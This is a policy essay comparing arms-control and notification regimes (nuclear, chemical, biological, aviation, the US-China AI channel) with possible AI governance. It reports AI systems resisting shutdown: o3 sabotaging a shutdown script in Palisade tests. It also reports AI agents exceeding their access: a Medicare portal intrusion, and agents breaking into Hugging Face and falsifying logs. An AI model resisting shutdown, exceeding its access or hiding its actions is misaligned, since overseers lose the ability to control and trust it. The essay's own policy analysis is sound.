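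Nuclear law also has rules for material that moves between civilian and military use. The standard safeguards agreement lets a state without nuclear weapons withdraw material from inspection to fuel a submarine, as long as it does not make a bomb. Australia and Brazil, which both plan nuclear-powered submarines, have been negotiating with the IAEA over how this would work. In the other direction, a 1997 convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste exempts military waste until a government permanently transfers it to a civilian programme. Civilian safety rules then apply, much as the EU AI Act applies to a military system when a hospital uses it.

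States that cheated mostly used hidden sites instead of taking material from inspected ones. The boundary around declared civilian material has therefore held fairly well, but it offered little protection against undeclared programmes until inspectors gained wider access.

### Chemical weapons and the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies to soldiers and civilians alike. Under its general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A waterworks may therefore use chlorine that would be illegal in a bomb. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, agriculture and protection against chemical weapons. Armies may also use toxic chemicals for purposes that do not depend on their toxicity as a method of warfare.

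A purpose rule can cover substances that nobody has put on a list. Novichok nerve agents were not on the treaty's lists until members voted to add them in 2019, but the treaty had always banned making them as weapons. In its *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, Britain's foreign ministry accuses Russia of using Novichok in Britain, where it killed Dawn Sturgess in 2018, and against the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in 2020.

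Police may use CS tear gas against a riot, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. Thirty-four countries and the EU called on Russia to stop using riot-control gas in Ukraine, according to Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. Laboratories had confirmed CS in samples from a Ukrainian trench. Russia denies using illegal munitions. Laboratory tests can identify the gas, but investigators still have to establish who used it and for what purpose.

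Inspectors cannot check every user's purpose, so routine inspections depend on which chemicals a site handles and in what quantities. The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists, with the tightest limits on chemicals such as sarin that have almost no use outside weapons. Companies that make large amounts of many other organic chemicals must also declare their plants. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects both military and industrial sites, as its *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026) notes. It may be doing too few industrial inspections, since the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) calls for restoring the number to 241.

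Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection of another member's site, including a military one. Wasil and colleagues explain that the accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council within 12 hours can stop the inspection. Yet no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. An accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and might expect the accused state to request an inspection in return.

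Each member must also set up a national authority and write the treaty's prohibitions into its own law. The OPCW deals with governments, which in turn deal with companies. Other laws cover ordinary plant safety. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, but such an accident would not break the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The system failed in Syria for more than a decade. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but its forces continued to use chemical weapons, and the OPCW suspended its voting rights in 2021. Russia protected the Syrian government with its veto in the Security Council. After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in. OPCW (2026) reports that its staff had visited 20 locations since March 2025, and that at least two could be sites Syria should have declared.

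In May 2026 inspectors found undeclared chemical munitions, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, according to UN News' *Syria*. Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* reports that the OPCW restored Syria's rights in July and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. Inspectors have had legal authority to look for these weapons since 2013, but they made this progress only with a government that wanted to help them.

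### The OPCW and AI companies

An AI model that helps someone design a nerve agent could undermine the Chemical Weapons Convention even if no chemicals change hands. A 15-member working group studied this problem during 2025 and published its findings as the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The European Union and the United States helped pay for the work, and China hosted one of the meetings, so rivals can evidently still cooperate on this subject.

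The group found that AI already helps chemists plan how to make a substance and predict its toxicity. The same tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to make a weapon. Automated laboratories that customers operate remotely might add to the danger. Some of the signs of a weapons programme that inspectors look for could change if fewer skilled people need to be present.

Half of the group's 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI, for example to process declarations and train inspectors. In a few others, the group recommends that OPCW staff keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, warn these companies of the risks and build partnerships with AI developers. It also recommends that staff draw up signs of misuse for governments to watch for, such as unusual queries on a synthesis platform. None of the recommendations would give the OPCW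 power over an AI company.

Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, regards this as the main gap. Anthropic has advertised for a policy manager who would design tests of what its models can do with chemical weapons and explosives, and OpenAI has reportedly advertised a similar job. The test results could interest the OPCW, but it cannot compel either company to disclose them. Sofi wants developers to submit their tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to an outside body with the expertise to judge them.

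The OPCW, too, relies on each government to obtain information from chemical companies rather than regulating them directly, so governments could close much of this gap through national law, without amending the treaty. A national AI regulator could require developers to test whether their models help people make chemical weapons, and to share a summary of the results with the country's authority under the convention. That authority could warn the OPCW about a serious new risk. The results would need protection, because a detailed account of what a model gets right about nerve agents would also help someone trying to poison people.

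This would connect an existing arms-control body to AI safety regulation at little cost. It would work best in countries that already have a regulator with power over frontier developers. The United States has no such regulator at the federal level.

### Biological weapons and laboratory safety

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. According to Wasil and colleagues, it has 187 parties and a permanent support unit of three people. Since 1987 the parties have been expected to submit annual reports on laboratories, biodefence programmes and disease outbreaks, but nobody verifies the reports.

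Civilian laboratory safety developed separately. National regulators and research funders set rules for work with dangerous organisms, often using four increasingly strict biosafety levels. The World Health Organization publishes non-binding guidance. A safety inspector may check whether a laboratory's air filters work and who has access to its anthrax, but has no general duty to report to the weapons convention. AI companies have already borrowed the idea of graded precautions, and Belfield notes that some use "AI Safety Levels" named after biosafety levels.

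The Soviet Union exploited the weakness of this arrangement almost from the start. From 1973 to 1991 its Biopreparat programme secretly developed biological weapons under cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. It employed more than 50,000 people, according to Wasil and colleagues, and Soviet scientists prepared some of the pathogens for use in intercontinental missiles. The treaty failed to detect the programme, and Western governments learned its scale from two senior scientists who defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

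Military secrecy also made an accident worse. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit a military cause until 1992. Disclosure would have revealed a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Civilian biosafety rules could do little, because nobody outside the armed forces could inspect the laboratory or find out what had escaped.

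Governments tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001. Its ambassador argued that a cheating government could still hide substantial work in facilities it did not have to declare. Wasil and colleagues also cite concern about proprietary information, and Belfield writes that the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against the protocol to protect trade secrets. AI companies could make both objections, because a data centre can be as easy to misdescribe as a fermentation plant and companies will want to keep their training methods secret.

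### Civil aviation and state aircraft

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the rules for international civil aviation. Article 3 excludes state aircraft, which it defines as aircraft in military, customs or police service. The classification depends on use, so an airliner can become a state aircraft when an air force uses it to carry troops.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards for civil flights and audits how well national regulators apply them, but it does not audit air forces. Article 3 of the Chicago Convention forbids state aircraft, which include military ones, to fly over another country without permission. It also requires governments to regulate their own state aircraft with "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft, so air forces reserve airspace for exercises and warn airlines about missile tests. An air force can meet this requirement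 while keeping its aircraft and missions secret.

The boundary between civil and military aviation failed on 1 September 1983, when Korean Air Lines Flight 007 strayed into Soviet airspace on its way from Alaska to Seoul. Soviet air defence treated the Boeing 747 as an American spy plane, and a fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. Within days President Ronald Reagan announced that civil aircraft would be able to use GPS, the US military's satellite navigation system, when it was ready. Accurate navigation could keep other crews from straying off course.

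ICAO's members also amended the convention in 1984 by adding Article 3 bis. It bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, but allows them to order an intruder to land. It also requires them to forbid the use of civil aircraft for purposes that conflict with the convention, such as spying. The amendment took effect only in 1998, after enough governments had ratified it.

Armed forces have continued to shoot down airliners. A US warship destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 people, and a Russian-made missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298. In May 2025 ICAO's Council found that Russia had breached its duties in the MH17 case. Russia disputes the finding. Both disasters happened during armed conflicts, when crews had little time to identify an aircraft. The due-regard rule seems to work well in the ordinary conditions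 of nearly all flights, but much less well when a commander fears an attack.

### Which features carry over to AI

Due regard would probably be the easiest rule to copy. A government could exempt its military models from civilian licensing and still promise to protect civilians from the models' errors. It might have to isolate a training system from public networks, test whether an agent stays within its assigned targets, and warn a foreign hospital if the agent accidentally entered the hospital's records. None of this would require an inspector in a defence laboratory. However, outsiders would notice many breaches only after an accident, and intelligence agencies would be reluctant to admit whose agent had caused it.

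Holding governments responsible for their companies would also be feasible. Klyman and Piliero point to the Outer Space Treaty, under which countries answer for what their companies do in space. If the United States had to answer to Australia in the same way for the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal, it would have a stronger reason to make companies report such incidents promptly. Together with national authorities like those in the chemical regime, this duty would give other governments someone to call and a legal basis for complaint.

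A rule about purposes is useful only where states agree which purposes are illegitimate. They agree about chemical warfare, so the Chemical Weapons Convention already prohibits a nerve agent designed by an AI model. They have no comparable agreement about breaking into foreign networks or choosing targets with AI. Purpose is also harder to infer from model weights than from chemicals. Several tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient are suspicious if there is no industrial customer for them, but model weights look the same whether their owner plans to run a hospital or an intelligence operation.

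Controls on supply carry over well to chips but badly to models. A few countries can decide who receives the best chips, and Belfield argues that chip production is even more concentrated than production of the equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. But a chip sold for civilian work can run a military model, just as the research reactor Canada supplied to India could make plutonium for the country's nuclear test. No exporter can withhold a model once its developer has published the weights.

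Help with peaceful uses has encouraged countries to join both the IAEA and the OPCW, and Wasil and colleagues suggest similar incentives for AI. The Indian case shows that recipients can misuse such help. Providing access to a frontier model through the supplier's servers would be safer than providing a copy of its weights, because the supplier could watch for misuse and cut off a customer. But customers would have to trust the supplier's government not to cut them off for political reasons.

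The NPT's division between countries with and without nuclear weapons would be much harder to reproduce. The treaty's inspections fall mainly on countries without the bomb. An AI regime on the same pattern would inspect most of the world and exempt the armed forces of the United States and China, the countries with the most capable models. Other governments accepted this inequality in the NPT partly because the nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament, and many now complain about how little disarmament followed.

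Technical rules for AI would also have to change much faster than these treaties usually have. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has impeded updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which works by consensus, and that other countries have therefore imposed some controls on their own. An AI agency could avoid such delays by letting a qualified majority change compute thresholds, while states kept a veto over new kinds of obligation.

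Enforcement is the least promising part to copy. The IAEA and the OPCW can refer serious violations to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. A similar AI agency could therefore never get the Council to sanction either country. Other countries would have to impose penalties themselves, for example by refusing to supply chips. That might worry China, but the United States would have less to fear because it designs most advanced chips.

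## The case for stopping short of arms control

Many people who follow AI want governments to hold off on arms control for now. Some, mostly in the United States, expect a treaty to weaken their side. Others mainly want to prevent an accidental conflict, and think hotlines and notification rules could help without limiting what either side builds.

### The fear that China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, a US research institute, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who founded several semiconductor companies. In their view, American companies would obey a treaty because US law would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. China also trails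 in frontier models and chips, so it would gain ground if a treaty slowed only the Americans.

They compare this with the Treaty of Versailles, which Germany broke while other governments knew and did nothing, and with Soviet violations during the Cold War. They also cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude Code tool for 80 to 90% of the work and broke into about four of some 30 targets. The campaign shows that China spies with AI, as the United States reportedly does too, but it is little evidence of whether China would keep an agreement, since no agreement forbade the campaign.

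Dodge and Hochberg also consider AI unsuited to arms control, which works by counting weapons and capping their number. The same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory when it switched from one to the other. They disclose that Claude 4.7, an Anthropic model, largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument.

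Instead of a treaty, Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, cloud computing, software and skilled workers. They cite estimates that the West could keep its hold on these supplies for five to ten years, but they admit that current controls have gaps. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations had sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg treat such gaps as evidence that nobody could enforce a treaty.

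The leaks also count against their own policy, because officials who cannot find smuggled chips for a treaty cannot find them for an export ban either. The best reply is that an export ban helps the United States even if it only slows China down, whereas a treaty might fail completely if it missed one large secret project.

Their case for speed is weaker. They report tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3, an American model, sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven. The tests were contrived, but if American developers cannot fully control their models, keeping chips from China will not solve that problem, and going faster may make it worse.

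### Extending the lead before any bargain

Some US policymakers would negotiate eventually, but only once the US has a larger lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres.

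A US lead in AI can make Washington more willing to hold talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, believes Trump approved talks with China partly because Trump is confident that the United States is ahead, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But Chan thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

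It is harder to see why a longer lead would persuade Beijing. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. A country that expects to catch up has little reason to accept terms that reflect its present weakness. A separate objection is that unequal powers rarely agree on limits.

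Export controls may also erode the advantage they create. Bessent says China is ordering few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own, although he thinks it is probably many years behind. If Chinese chips improve, Washington will have less to offer in a bargain, so its best time to negotiate could come well before its lead is as long as it would like.

### Deterrence through the threat of sabotage

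*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes relying on threats instead of a treaty. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI and is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

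If either the United States or China came close to building a superintelligence that would let it dominate every other country, the other would have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it was finished. The rival could start with espionage and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and go as far as bombing data centres. A government that expects this response has little to gain from racing for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this kind of deterrence already exists to some extent. They want governments to make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke sabotage and by building data centres away from cities.

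The main reply is that neither side could tell when to act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American dominance would do China 100 units of harm and that retaliation for sabotage would do it 20. If sabotage were sure to work, it would make sense once China thought the American project had more than a 20% chance of success. But a data centre looks much the same from outside whether that chance is 5% or 50%, and a better training method might leave no visible trace. China could attack an ordinary project by mistake, or wait until it was too late. Nuclear deterrence is less sensitive to such errors because a country can still retaliate after an attack, while sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds.

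Threats of sabotage also make accidents more dangerous. If Washington had announced that it might secretly attack Chinese AI projects, and a stray American agent then entered a Chinese data centre, officials there would have good reason to think the attack had begun.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

Governments use confidence-building measures to make such misunderstandings less likely. In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, although their officials had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024.

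Each government published its own account. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American one. The Chinese one is *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

| | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
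| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. This probably makes no practical difference, since US agencies now use the term for AI in general.

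More importantly, the White House did not say what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. The statements also do not name the officials who would use the channel. China's foreign ministry mentions a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces, but lists it separately from the AI agreement. The AI channel could therefore be civilian, although the United States first proposed it for incidents that threaten national security.

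Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds for notification. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, would expect one when an agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources. Chan suggested serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks with AI, and would want both leaders told quickly about an incident involving nuclear command systems. The channel might carry notifications every month under Triolo's threshold, while Chan's might not have covered the Australian intrusion.

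War on the Rocks (2026) explains that the dialogue and the channel are not arms control because they do not slow either country's AI development, change the balance of power between them, or include verification or enforcement. This suits the Trump administration. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

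Modest measures can still be useful. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid miscalculation. In 2013 the two governments extended the work of their nuclear risk reduction centres to cyber incidents. According to War on the Rocks, Washington and Beijing came close to war in the spring of 2026 over an intelligence report that AI had generated and that was false. A working channel might help in such a case. But governments can easily drop voluntary measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing military information under the Vienna Document, a European transparency agreement.

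Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for better coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails" but gave no details or timetable, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports.

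Neither account mentions a session of the Dialogue or says the channel is working. Earlier in November, Bessent said the two sides were still establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The leaders clearly talked about AI, but it is uncertain whether their officials held the exchange both governments had promised. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

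Bessent described a more ambitious result on 20 November, saying the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This would go well beyond their countries' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work. A commander could perhaps comply by approving a plan that an AI model had written. Most hacking by intelligence agencies would probably not count as a major military operation.

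### An accident that looks like an attack

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says that if an accident like the OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal involved the United States and China, it is unclear how either country would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately.

Suppose an American company is testing an agent on ordinary civilian work, and the agent enters the network of China's health ministry. Staff who discover the intrusion can see when it started, which files the intruder opened and perhaps that the connection came from an American data centre. But a criminal, a spy or a faulty test could have left the same traces. Even proof that the intruder was a commercial AI model would not rule out spying, because the NSA reportedly uses such models against Chinese networks.

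| What the ministry needs to know | Who knows it | What would point to an accident |
|---|---|---|
| What task and permissions the agent had | The company | Nobody asked it to enter the network |
| How it got there | Mostly the company | It was looking for something unrelated |
| Whose work it was doing | The company and its customer | No government agency had ordered the test |
| Which other systems it entered | The company and any other victims | The systems have nothing in common |
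| What it opened, copied or changed | The ministry and the company | It ignored sensitive files |

The company holds nearly all of this evidence, and its records could be wrong. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. The agents falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. After an incident like that, an honest company could unknowingly give China a false account.

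A hotline warning could also come late. The three months in the Australian case included two delays. OpenAI was slow to detect the intrusion, and then took between ten days and six weeks to report it. A hotline could have shortened only the second delay. To shorten the first, companies have to monitor their agents better.

Chinese officials are also more likely to believe the explanation if it arrives before they discover the intrusion, because spies rarely announce themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that the officials at first consider an attack three times as likely as an accident. They think an innocent company would have a 50% chance of reporting an intrusion before they noticed it, and a spy agency only a 2% chance. An early report would then make an accident about eight times as likely as an attack. If the officials had already found the intruder, the message would hardly change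 the odds, because both the company and the spy agency would call it an accident.

American officials might not have information to share through the channel in time. Triolo points out that both governments first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to them. California's incident reports go to the state, so a federal official who received a call from Beijing might have to start by phoning the companies one by one.

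### Three models for notification

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with dangerous encounters between American and Soviet warships. The two navies agreed to keep their distance, signal their intentions and stop simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships. They exchanged information about collisions through their naval attachés and met regularly to review incidents, but the agreement did not require either navy to give up any ships.

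A similar agreement for AI might require agents to identify themselves and stay out of hospitals and power grids. It would be harder to apply because a network administrator may not know who sent an agent, whereas a captain can see which ship is aiming at him. Both governments would also have to take each other's calls. After the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

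Governments wrote the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in 1986 because of Soviet silence after Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April, and the Soviet Union announced the accident only two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. The convention was ready within five months. When an accident could send a significant amount of radiation across a border, the state must immediately notify the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA, of its time, place and nature.

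The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers military reactors, including those on submarines, because it applies to any nuclear reactor "wherever located". Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, although all five recognised nuclear powers said in 1986 that they would do it. States could accept the duty to report reactor accidents because it is triggered by harm to other countries and does not let anyone inspect the submarine.

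The International Health Regulations, which took effect in their present form in 2007, set a stricter deadline. A government has 48 hours to assess a report of a worrying outbreak and another 24 to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if the outbreak could be an international emergency. Officials ask whether the outbreak is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO. Each country also keeps a contact point that the WHO can reach at any hour.

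| | Incidents at Sea Agreement | Early Notification Convention | International Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a state reports | Collisions and other incidents between the two navies | Accidents that could spread significant radiation abroad | Possible international health emergencies |
| Deadline | None in hours | Immediately | 24 hours after assessment |
| Military activity | The whole subject | All reactors, with weapons voluntary | No general exemption |
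| How others might find out anyway | Their own crews | Radiation monitors | Patients, doctors and news reports |

None of these agreements guarantees honesty. In 2017 monitors across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that probably came from the southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there. The WHO learned of the first COVID-19 cases from public reports on 31 December 2019 and had to ask China for confirmation. Prompt reporting can also harm whoever reports. When South Africa announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, other countries banned flights from the region within days. An AI company that reports an accident quickly may likewise expect lawsuits and investigations.

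The nuclear convention offers the most useful rule for AI, and the health regulations offer the most useful deadline. A government could promise to report within 24 hours of learning that an AI agent from its territory had entered another state's systems without authorisation, whether a company or an army ran the agent. The promise would need an exception for deliberate espionage, which no government would report. AI also has no equivalent of the Swedish radiation monitors, since a victim may never notice an intruder that leaves few traces.

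### A pathogen or a missile

The comparison with disease supports a broader argument against making arms control the priority. Governments can count each other's missiles and negotiate over them because each missile belongs to a government that decides when to launch it. A pathogen spreads by copying itself, among allies and rivals alike, and may harm the country it came from. If AI risk is more like a pathogen, early warning and better defences should do more good than a treaty between two armed forces.

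Open-weight models are the best evidence for this view. In January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which performed about as well in mathematics and programming. Dodge and Hochberg report that Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei added R1 to their services within days or weeks.

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a preview version of Mythos had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. If open models stay less than a year behind, as Semafor estimates, anyone might be able to download a comparable model by April 2027. An agreement that restrained only the NSA and its Chinese counterpart would not stop a criminal gang from using it. Hospitals would benefit more if AI developers shared the vulnerabilities early with software companies and those companies fixed them in time.

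However, the lag could also be a reason to limit training, since open models would probably improve more slowly if the leading developers held back. Dodge and Hochberg think DeepSeek almost certainly trained R1 on the outputs of Western models. Model weights also spread only when someone publishes or steals them, and a government can ban publication in advance, whereas it cannot ban a virus from mutating.

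The comparison with disease outbreaks is least convincing for deliberate use by states. An outbreak benefits almost nobody, so governments share an interest in stopping it, but an intelligence agency gains from a model that can break into a rival's networks. The comparison also doesn't rule out arms control. Because a disease can start by accident or on purpose, governments report outbreaks under the International Health Regulations and also ban germ weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention, though the ban is weakly enforced.

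## Whether military and civilian uses can be told apart

Frontier models are harder to classify as civilian or military than missiles are, because a hospital and an intelligence agency can run the same model. A separate civilian regime needs a boundary between such uses that regulators can identify, and supporters of a single regime think no such boundary exists. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who have done the most systematic work on this problem, point out that almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states have managed to limit many of these technologies. They ask why some are easier to limit than others.

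### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

Their answer depends on how easily military uses can be told apart from civilian ones (distinguishability) and how widely the technology is used (integration). A state needs more information to detect cheating if a rival's weapons look like civilian goods. Sharing that information is more dangerous for the rival when the technology is widely used, because an inspector who comes to check one weapon may learn about many others.

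Vaynman and Volpe use four attributes to judge how easily military and civilian uses of a technology can be told apart. The first is its physical properties. A warship looks different from a cargo ship, but some germs with both peaceful and military uses are too small to see. The second is the development pathway, the route from design to finished product. Civilian and military versions may share one production line or need separate factories. The third is doctrine and deployment, which covers where and how the owner uses the technology. The fourth is how quickly the owner could turn a civilian version into a weapon, since a slow conversion gives rivals time to notice. When these attributes conflict, Vaynman and Volpe decide which matters most for the technology in question.

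Integration has two attributes, pervasiveness and marginal cost. Pervasiveness is the range and depth of a technology's uses. Marginal cost is what it costs to make and use one more unit, which matters because cheap technologies spread. Vaynman and Volpe score integration separately for the armed forces and the civilian economy. Armies use artillery for many purposes, but civilians use it for little besides avalanche control. The reverse is true of chemical weapons, which only a few specialised military units handle, while the chemical industry supplies much of the economy.

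Combining the two dimensions gives four outcomes:

| | Niche technology | Widely integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects for agreement (long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites) | Modest prospects, with states relying on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| Hard to tell apart | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspections (nuclear and chemical technology) | "Dead zone", where agreements usually fail (cyber weapons, modern drones, satellites since 1970) |

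In the dead zone, states need intrusive inspections to detect cheating but cannot safely allow them. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are almost as hard to tell apart as those of any technology in the dead zone, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But an inspector at such a plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, so governments have been willing to let inspectors in. Shipyards, by contrast, hold many secrets, but a battleship's guns and armour are so obvious that the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors.

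### Missiles, satellites and the strength of the evidence

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 armament technologies, which they count as 29 episodes because five changed category over time. Two episodes fall in the most favourable category and five in the dead zone. Six involve niche technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and 16 involve widely integrated technologies whose uses are easy to tell apart.

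Long-range rockets are the most instructive case. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. US intelligence had already located the main Soviet space sites, but the space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the missile force, so American negotiators asked to inspect space-launch sites as well as missile bases. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

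By the early 1970s, space launchers and missiles had become easier to tell apart. Launchers had grown larger to lift heavier payloads, and they still took off from well-known sites with extensive equipment around them, while the missiles now stood in underground silos. US intelligence distinguished the two easily in a 1971 estimate, and Washington stopped demanding inspections. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) then produced limits on long-range missiles.

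Military and civilian uses of spacecraft became harder to tell apart over time. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but has no verification provisions, because US officials were confident that they could recognise a Soviet bomb in space. During the 1970s, spacecraft became better at approaching and docking with satellites, and a craft that can repair a satellite can also disable one. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In the first round, the Soviet Union repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle, which the United States considered civilian but could not prove to be harmless.

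The missile case does not prove the theory. In the same years the Soviet arsenal caught up with the American one and reconnaissance satellites improved, and either change could have made agreement easier. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 estimate attributed the improvement to differences between the rockets themselves. They also do not claim that technology alone decides whether states agree.

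Five episodes are a small sample from which to infer a dead zone, and one of them, modern biotechnology, did produce a treaty. Vaynman and Volpe count that treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, as support for their argument because nobody can verify compliance with it. That is reasonable, but it also means that states will sometimes sign an agreement they cannot check.

### What the theory implies for AI

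Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI systems to look the same as civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code. Telling them apart would require access to a system's inner workings, and states would refuse it because they would be using the same methods throughout their armed forces and industry. Neither more experience with AI nor a more equal balance between the United States and China would remove this obstacle.

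One proposal is that states manage behaviour instead of capabilities. A rule that no AI agent may interfere with another country's power grid, for instance, does not require anyone to inspect the agent. The disadvantage is that other states can respond only after the damage is done.

CISAC's *Dual Use Deception* (2024) announces a talk by Vaynman and Volpe at a Stanford University security centre. It puts foundation models, the broadly trained models on which developers build other products, in the dead zone. But it suggests studying how these models change existing weapons, since states have a better chance of governing those weapons. For example, a treaty could still limit the number of armed ships even if nobody could inspect the software that steers them.

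The forecast for AI does not come directly from the data set, which covers only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors, improvements such as stealth, support functions such as communications, and methods of manufacturing. They describe AI as an enabling technology for many other capabilities, which seems to exclude it. But they include tools for attacking computer networks, and a frontier model that can break into a network by itself is arguably such a tool.

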